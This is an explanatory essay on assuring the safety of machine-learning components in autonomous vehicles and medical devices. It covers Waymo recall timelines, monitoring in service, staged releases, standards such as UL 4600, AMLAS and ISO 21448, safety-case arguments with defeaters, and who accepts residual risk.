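### Response times in three Waymo recalls

The dates in Waymo's recall filings show how quickly one company went from a problem in operation to a correction. The day counts in the table start from the first event listed in each filing.

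| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event listed | 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 11 April 2026 |
| First restriction on driving | None listed | 20 April (same day) | 20 April or later (day 9 or later) |
| Software fix begins | 5 November (day 44) | Still in development at filing | 16 June (day 66) |
| All affected cars have the fix | 17 November (day 56) | Still in development at filing | 29 June (day 79) |

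Restricting the cars was much faster than changing their software. According to its filing with NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the construction-zone events of 18 May, but took another four weeks to begin the software update. For the school buses, the filing lists no restriction in the six weeks before the update.

The figures depend heavily on which incident they are counted from. For flooding, the NHTSA filing starts from 20 April, when the car was swept away in San Antonio. But WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) mentions an empty Waymo car that had to be pulled from high water in the same city on 4 April. Counted from 4 April, the restriction took 16 days, during which a fleet providing half a million trips a week completes more than a million. However, the recall covers only faster roads, and the earlier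 car may not have been on one.

The school-bus timeline could also start on 20 August, when Waymo first released the faulty software, 33 days before the first event it knew of. Waymo found that event through its own monitoring, three days before the first traffic citation. This is some evidence that the monitoring worked, but Waymo could still have missed an earlier event.

A fast response may also be ineffective. In construction zones, the problem came back after Waymo's first mitigations and again after the software update. A company that took a month longer but solved the problem would look worse in this table.

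The comparison shows how long people remained exposed to a known problem. It cannot show whether Waymo is quick by industry standards, because it covers only three recalls by one company, each involving a different danger and relying on the company's own chronology.

### Did the school-bus fix work?

Waymo told the Austin school district (Austin ISD) on 5 November that it had updated the software to resolve the issue. In a later letter, the district counted five more violations after that date. In one of them, a car passed the bus moments after a pupil had crossed in front of it, while the pupil was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving in Austin during the hours when buses collect and drop off pupils.

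On 24 November, Topka (2025) of NHTSA emailed Waymo (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*) to ask whether the company had done so and whether it had a suitable fix, noting that the district had documented 19 incidents. Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

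Both sides could have been right, because the update reached the fleet gradually between 5 and 17 November and some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. Settling the matter would require knowing each car's software version and how many buses it met. UL 4600 requires companies to link indicator data to the version of the system that produced them.

Every affected car had the fix by the time of the incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026, which the NTSB is investigating, so the gradual update cannot explain them. The software change could not have prevented the remote assistant's wrong answer on 12 January. A company that counts only "passed a school bus" events will see that the problem continues, but to choose the next repair it also has to record why each car moved.

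The November release also changed the cars' behaviour around school buses in other ways. Even if violations had stopped, the count alone would not have shown which change was responsible.

### What the record of operation leaves out

Rare harm provides little feedback. Suppose a fleet drives 50 million miles a quarter, and an update doubles its expected deaths from 0.5 to 1 per quarter. The chance of a quarter without a death falls from 61 to 37 percent, so a quarter with no deaths is quite likely either way. If the same update doubles near misses from 500 to 1,000, the company will notice within days.

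Leading indicators are useful only if they predict harm. An update could reduce hard braking because the car drives more smoothly or because it misses more pedestrians. UL 4600 therefore strongly recommends comparing what these indicators predict with the harm that later occurs. For deaths this comparison takes years, so companies have to rely mostly on less severe crashes.

Data from operation also has gaps. In the Cruise crash, a count based on the software's own classifications would have missed the worst part of the accident, the dragging of the trapped woman. Hospital staff may also leave an error unreported if they expect to be blamed for it, so a fall in reported errors may mean that care has improved or that staff have become more afraid. Engineers need some evidence that does not come from the system or the people they are checking, such as the recordings the Austin school district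 used.

Ratiu and colleagues accept that there may be no sufficient set of indicators for a complex system in an open world. They propose further indicators to check whether the first set is working. One signals when a serious accident happens without a warning from any lower-level indicator. Another signals when the same violation returns after a repair, as happened with Waymo in construction zones. Ratiu and colleagues had not yet tested these further indicators on a real fleet, and the indicators would also miss a danger that never appears in the data.

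### Releasing a change in stages

People on the street are exposed to a system while its developer learns from it, and most of them never agreed to take part. Staged deployment limits how many people a new fault can affect. Krentsel and colleagues recommend starting with simulation and recorded data, then running the new version in shadow mode, releasing it to a small group and finally extending it to everyone, with automatic checks and a tested way to roll back.

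A small trial mostly reveals common faults. If a fault appears once in 10,000 trips, a trial of 1,000 trips has less than a 10 percent chance of revealing it, while a trial of 30,000 trips has a 95 percent chance. If a fleet that makes 500,000 trips a week started operating without a trial, the fault would appear about 50 times in the first week. The trial also has to include the conditions the vehicles will face in operation. Even a million trips during the school holidays would provide little evidence of how the vehicles respond to school buses.

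When a new version repairs a known defect, releasing it cautiously in stages leaves some cars with the defect for longer. While Waymo was extending the school-bus fix across its fleet, some cars continued to drive with the old software. A company can shorten this period by skipping stages, but it then risks introducing another fault. Alternatively, it can protect people by restricting the cars that are still waiting for the fix.

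Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe how each period of operation without a failure can justify a longer one. With no other information, *n* hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another *n*. But if engineers already have strong reasons to believe that a system contains no dangerous faults, conservative Bayesian inference can support confidence in about 10*n* more hours. After 10,000 hours of testing, they could justify running a few copies of the system for a total of 100,000 hours in the first year. If no failure occurs in that year, they could justify a million hours, and three more tenfold steps lead to a billion.

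Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping, and they doubt that it works for learned components. The strong prior belief has to come from understanding how the system works, which isn't possible for a network with millions of parameters. Bootstrapping also assumes that the system stays the same, but each update can create a new gap, as Waymo's August 2025 release did.

### Duties to monitor systems in service

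Companies must watch for defects. Waymo submitted its recall reports under a US regulation, 49 CFR Part 573, which requires manufacturers to report a defect within five working days of determining that it affects safety. The regulation's deadline does not limit how long they take to make that determination. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the school-bus recall on 2 December 2025, 71 days after the first known event and 15 days after the last car received the fix.

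Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. These reports help with lagging indicators, but they miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to report safety-relevant occurrences in service. UL 4600, a voluntary standard, calls for much more detailed monitoring than crash reporting, but it binds a company only if the company adopts it or a regulator or contract requires it.

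Medical-device law places more weight on continuous monitoring. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data throughout a device's lifetime and use the data to update their assessment of the device's benefits and risks. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, and about malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again.

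The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes when it authorises a device. In the plan, the manufacturer states what it intends to change, how it will test each change and what effect it expects. It can then retrain a learned component within the plan's limits without applying again each time. This shortens the last step of the feedback loop for changes that the manufacturer foresaw. A correction for an unforeseen problem may fall outside the plan and need a new review, during which the manufacturer either leaves the device in use or withdraws it.

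## What should a safety case say about the gap, and when is the remaining risk acceptable?

People who monitor a system in service can only check assumptions that somebody has written down, and the safety case is a natural place to write them. If it contains little more than good test results, readers have to guess where the real world might differ from the modelled one. Engineers can instead turn each possible difference into a claim that needs its own evidence, so that reviewers can see how well each claim is supported.

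### A worked argument for a pedestrian detector

In this invented example, a company wants to run small driverless buses in a town centre. Part of its safety case concerns the learned component that detects people.

- *Claim:* if a person in the bus's path is visible from 20 metres away, the detector reports the person early enough for the bus to stop, in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters.
- *Context:* the bus drives on one mapped route, in daylight, without snow, at no more than 30 km/h.

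"Early enough" means at a distance of 20 metres. With the delays from the earlier braking example, a bus at 30 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop on a wet road, which leaves 6 metres to spare. The claim does not cover a child who steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead, so another part of the safety case has to address that situation.

The company supports the claim with one sub-claim for each of the five sources of mismatch.

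| Source | Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | The camera lens is clean whenever the bus moves | A lens check before each trip | Mud can hit the lens during a trip | Repeat the check every second and stop the bus if it fails |
| Scope | The list of people to detect covers everyone who uses the street | Two weeks of observation, accident records, a review by residents | The observers saw nobody lying in the road, but it could happen | Make the bus stop for any large obstacle, human or not |
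| Model fidelity | The bus can stop within 20 metres | 60 test stops on dry and wet tracks | The bus was empty in every test | Repeat the tests with a full load |
| Training data | The detector meets the target for every group on the list | No misses in 3,000 independent test encounters for most groups | Only 400 encounters involved wheelchair users | None yet |
| Uncertainty | A condition nobody listed will not make the bus hit someone | A separate emergency brake that uses a laser | An unlisted condition could defeat both the camera and the laser | Start with a few buses and an attendant on board, and state the remaining risk |

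The doubt about wheelchair users is serious. By the rule of three, 400 encounters without a miss are consistent with a miss rate of up to 3/400, or about one in 133, while the claim allows at most one in 1,000. The company could stage another 2,600 encounters, or keep the attendant on board until it has collected them.

The safety case should not solve the problem by pooling the groups, because the pooled result can look fine even when the detector does poorly on a small group. If wheelchair users make up one in 200 encounters, a detector that misses one in 133 of them adds only about one miss per 27,000 encounters to the overall figure.

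Even if all five sub-claims are true, someone still has to explain why they are enough. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, use an earlier proposal that attaches a separate argument about confidence to each of a safety case's context, its evidence, and the reasoning from evidence to claim. For the bus, engineers would ask how the company knows that no bus will drive in snow, whether the test encounters resemble the town's streets, and whether detection at 20 metres prevents collisions.

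### Doubts as part of the argument

A reason to doubt a claim is called a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a set of argument patterns associated with the British firm Adelard, distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a video in which the detector misses a child. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim. For example, if the people in the test encounters were all employees who knew where the bus would go, the detector may still be good enough, but the test no longer shows it.

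Engineers have always had such doubts, but they often leave them out of the document. Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method, makes the search for doubts systematic. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that the search is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers can also write a counter-case, so the bus company might pay a second team to argue that the bus is unsafe.

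Engineers can respond to a defeater by showing that it is mistaken, changing the system or the argument to deal with it, or accepting it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this to the claim that a company's monitoring detects every new kind of cyberattack within a day. The company might accept the doubt as minor if the monitoring detects every attack but sometimes takes slightly longer than a day, but the doubt is much harder to accept if the monitoring misses some attacks altogether.

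Engineers can also gain confidence by combining alternative arguments that together rely on fewer assumptions, as *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes. For example, if the laser brake can stop the bus without the camera, the conclusion depends less on the camera's lens being clean.

Some engineers measure confidence by counting the defeaters, or doubts about the safety case, that they have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that gives this number beside the total. The bus company would score 3|5 after repeating its braking tests. But the score does not show how much confidence each resolved doubt adds. If the company added 20 trivial doubts and resolved them all, its score would rise to 23|25 without it learning anything more about wheelchair users.

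Defeaters do not remove the basic problem, because nobody can list a doubt they have not thought of. They can still cover some unlisted conditions, because engineers can write "something could defeat both sensors" without knowing what it would be.

### What the methods and standards ask for

Several organisations have published methods for building such arguments. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York for learned components. York's SACE guidance covers the whole system around the component. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, publishes SCSC-153B, a list of objectives that developers can use with any style of argument.

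Two of the main documents for road vehicles come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers dangers that arise even though nothing has broken. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in vehicles. The current edition of UL 4600 added driverless lorries (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

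| Approach | Edition | Assumptions and scope | Models and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | 2025 journal version | Describe the system, its surroundings and the component's task; log assumptions about deployment | Show that the test platform resembles the real one; justify the data as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
| SACE | First published in 2022; 2026 version | Argue about operation both inside and outside the defined setting | Use with AMLAS for learned components |
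| SCSC-153B | January 2022 | Define acceptably safe behaviour for the whole platform | Tolerate inputs that are inconsistent with the training inputs |
| Adelard templates | 2021 | State doubts about claims and answer them | Justify how the evidence raises confidence |
| ISO 21448 | First, June 2022 | Consider foreseeable misuse and conditions that expose weaknesses | Set criteria for acceptable risk and apply them to parts such as perception |
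| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, December 2024 | Derive safety requirements for the AI function | Address data quality and completeness |
| UL 4600 | Third, March 2023 | Assume that nobody supervises the driving; include people such as maintenance staff | Support every claim with valid evidence |

ISO is preparing a second edition of ISO 21448. The revision reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Suppose low sun makes the bus's detector miss people, and nobody has noticed. That scenario is unknown and hazardous. It becomes known if a test reveals the problem, and it stops being hazardous if the engineers then fix the detector or keep the bus off the road when the sun is low. The aim is to leave as few unknown, hazardous scenarios as possible, but nobody can count how many remain.

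AMLAS gives more detail about data. In one example, a car must detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95 percent of video frames. The data must include every feasible combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction of the sign and damage to it. Paterson and colleagues give three or four levels for each, which makes up to 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations.

Snowfall is not on the list, so a developer could meet the requirement without any images of it. But a reader from Norway would probably notice the omission much faster in the list than by looking through the images. Written requirements can also reveal a mismatch between the images and the roads where the car will be used. In the same example, the car is for British roads but the images come from Germany, so the developers have to remove signs that do not apply in Britain.

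AMLAS also assumes that the safety analysis of the whole system has identified the right requirements for the learned component. If that analysis missed a hazard, developers could follow all six stages correctly and still miss it. Paterson and colleagues therefore recommend combining AMLAS with a method for the wider system, such as SACE or ISO 21448.

Herd and Heinemann summarise UL 4600 as treating an argument as valid only if evidence supports every claim and that evidence rests on objective data. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that an independent assessor must check the safety case but may work for the developer. The assessor mainly checks whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts in the development team judge its technical substance.

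Such an audit can easily find a claim that has no evidence, such as the one about wheelchair users, but it is more likely to miss a claim that nobody thought to make. The standard helps by listing topics that developers must address, including interactions with bicycles, motorcycles and construction vehicles, according to UL Standards & Engagement.

### Should engineers remove every credible doubt?

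Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety case to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. They allow residual doubts only if someone has examined and accepted them. They set this standard mainly because the required failure rates are too low to confirm by testing. In aviation, a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the life of all aircraft of one type, which means about one failure per billion flight hours. A billion hours of testing would take about 115,000 years with one system, or more than a century with 1,000 copies.

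They think that the public may demand something similar of driverless cars. American drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. A car that was 100 times safer and averaged 25 mph would have about one fatal accident every 400 million hours. To justify such a figure before release, engineers have to understand why the system is safe, and an unanswered doubt is a sign that they do not.

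Since nobody understands a large network that well, Bloomfield and Rushby try to reduce how much depends on it. Their model is a nuclear power station, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in if the plant leaves its normal range, and a shutdown system stops it if necessary. Engineers concentrate on proving that the shutdown system is dependable. A car could similarly have main driving software, a separate safety system that may also use learned components, and a conventional emergency brake that is seldom needed.

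This works best when the last layer of protection does not need to recognise anything. A conventional navigation system can keep a drone inside a fixed block of airspace, whatever its learned components do. A shuttle bus on its own track needs far less perception than one sharing a street with pedestrians.

On an ordinary street, the last layer has to detect people and vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a conventional emergency brake is crude and does not cover every danger. They cite American Automobile Association tests in which such brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but did nothing against sideways collisions at junctions. A more capable guard would need learned perception, and engineers would then have to justify trusting the guard.

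Adding layers helps less than it seems to unless the layers fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to demonstrate this independence, because some scenes are difficult for every system.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to set their own thresholds for which doubts are credible or minor. A manager who wants to launch the bus in June may find the doubt about wheelchair users less credible than a wheelchair user would.

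### Can engineers accept uncertainty if they state it?

Burton and Herd expect some uncertainty to remain in any argument about a learned component on an open street. Nobody knows exactly how often each condition occurs there, so the failure rate in tests may differ from the real one by an unknown amount. They want engineers to state what kind of uncertainty affects each claim, using a scale from the economist Sheila Dow. For the bus, the four levels would be:

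1. chance variation from one encounter to the next;
2. the statistical uncertainty of the measured miss rate;
3. whether the test encounters are the right evidence for this street;
4. whether anyone understands which features of people and streets matter.

A confidence interval covers only levels 1 and 2. Burton and Herd find that evidence about monitors for unfamiliar inputs is especially weak at levels 3 and 4, because engineers can hardly define such inputs and seldom see them. More runs of the same test would narrow the interval but would not help with either problem.

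They recommend restricting the system to simpler conditions at first and repeating the safety analysis after each round of training and testing. As evidence from operation accumulates, the company can loosen the restrictions, but it must repeat the assurance process each time. If the evidence contradicts an assumption, the company may have to restrict the system further or withdraw it. Herd and Heinemann's method, which lowers confidence in a claim after violations on the road, automates a small part of this.

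This approach lets engineers admit what they do not know. If a company reports level 4 uncertainty about wheelchair users, its safety staff know where to look next. The approach also lets the company start operating before it knows everything, which it may need to do because some conditions only appear in operation.

A company could state a serious doubt, promise to reduce it and start carrying passengers the next day, leaving pedestrians to bear the risk while it gathers more information. For high confidence, Burton and Herd require engineers to have enough information at every level to make a precise judgement. Two assessors can still disagree about whether the information is sufficient, particularly at level 4, where the judgement is qualitative.

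In practice the two positions overlap. Bloomfield and Rushby would also restrict the system's surroundings, and Burton and Herd also recommend extra checks around the learned component. They disagree mainly about when the learned component can count as evidence of safety. Bloomfield and Rushby would give the bus's detector as little credit as possible and rely on the brake or a separate track. Burton and Herd would give the detector some credit, as long as the safety case stated how uncertain that credit was.

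### How safe is safe enough?

In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report on an April 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl, Germany. Engineers from companies such as Waymo, Bosch and Siemens met academics and an American accident investigator. The participants noted that ISO 21448 gives carmakers no guidance on how much residual risk is acceptable, and they did not agree on a figure.

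The group that discussed "safe enough" thought that being safer than human drivers on average would probably not be enough, partly because a new technology can move risk from some people to others. For example, driverless cars might reduce a city's total road deaths from 100 to 60 a year but increase pedestrian deaths from 20 to 30.

They also wanted companies to consider how uncertain a forecast is. Suppose one company expects its car to cause half as many deaths as human drivers, but its evidence is consistent with anything from a tenth as many to three times as many. Another expects 80 percent as many, with a range of 70 to 90 percent. The first company forecasts fewer deaths, but its car could turn out to be much more dangerous than human drivers. The group suggested collecting more data before deploying a car like the first one.

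Waiting can also lead to deaths. If the first car does halve the number of deaths, some people will die in crashes with human drivers that the car would have prevented while the company collects its data. Starting with a small fleet limits the harm if the forecast is wrong, but delays most of the benefit if the forecast is right.

Participants disagreed about whether a company should test without a safety driver while it is still building confidence. Some argued that it cannot sell a driverless car without first showing that the car works without a driver. This is reasonable, because a safety driver may prevent the failures that the test should reveal. Others saw driverless testing as marketing and wanted a safety driver until the company had finished gathering evidence. The Cruise crash supports their view, since a supervisor in the car might have stopped it from dragging the woman. But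 a safety driver does not always help, as Uber's crash in Tempe showed.

They also disagreed about learned components. Aviation participants in particular saw conventional safeguards as a way to gain confidence, although using them sacrifices much of a network's ability to handle new situations. Some experts expected that, for the foreseeable future, engineers would establish the dependability of these systems by experiment rather than by following a strict development process. This avoids relying on processes that nobody has shown to work for networks, but it requires the enormous amount of testing that Bloomfield and Rushby calculated.

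### Do safety cases actually expose gaps?

Published accounts of these methods consist mostly of case studies. Paterson and colleagues describe how clinicians, developers and safety engineers applied AMLAS to AI Clinician, which advises on sepsis treatment. The group found it hard to define the scope and the safety requirements, and had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the system's advice could lead to them. Other teams applied AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians and to a wildfire alert system.

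These studies show that people can use the method and that it makes them discuss assumptions, but not that a team with a safety case finds more gaps than a similar team that spends the same time on testing. Paterson and colleagues report no such comparison and say that their further evaluation will provide qualitative insights. The Safety Critical Systems Club wrote in 2022 that its objectives were not yet "proven through use", although several projects had applied them.

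The most informative case is an AI tool that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Its developers had applied AMLAS, but new hazards emerged once the tool was in clinical use. For example, it could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue on its map. A test that counts only correct diagnoses would score this as a success. The discovery led the team to re-examine the original hazard analysis, which had missed the hazard but gave them a written record to correct.

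A safety argument can also hide a gap, as it did with Watchkeeper, whose project team was highly confident that it had found every hazard. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) reports that safety cases have served traditional systems well but describes them as "floundering" with autonomous systems that use machine learning. This is the observation of experienced practitioners who were also proposing a replacement, and they give no count of successes and failures.

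### Who accepts the remaining risk?

Suppose the bus company has resolved every doubt it can, but still has only 400 test encounters with wheelchair users. Someone has to decide whether the bus may run.

The developer usually decides first and knows the system best. Waymo's own committees, for example, decided on the school-bus fix and recall. But a developer also loses money with every month of delay. Dagstuhl participants observed that companies may prioritize limiting their liability or complying with a standard over making a design safer.

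A regulator can refuse or withdraw permission to operate. Cruise lost its licence to operate in San Francisco after the 2023 crash, as Bloomfield and Rushby note. Standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases. However, a regulator who sees only the developer's documents may overlook what the developer overlooked. The Dagstuhl group therefore considered access to recorded data essential for regulators and crash investigators. The data should include errors that caused no accident, such as a misclassified object.

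The *operator*, such as a town that runs the bus or a hospital that uses a sepsis alert, knows the local conditions. Town officials may know that a care home on the route has 30 residents who use wheelchairs, which would make the missing test encounters much more important. But they probably cannot check how the detector works, so they depend on the developer to tell them where the evidence is weak.

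The people exposed to the risk seldom help decide whether it is acceptable. Unlike passengers, people crossing the road cannot choose which bus they are exposed to. Dagstuhl participants wanted a measure of safety that the public can understand. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* describes York's BIG Argument, which combines AMLAS and SACE with a method for ethical questions.

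The level of risk people will tolerate also varies between cultures and over time. Dagstuhl participants noted that the public accepted much higher risks in the early days of steam railways. To have a real say, people need to know about the doubts that affect them. If the bus company publishes only its overall miss rate, wheelchair users cannot find out that its evidence about them comes from 400 encounters rather than 3,000.
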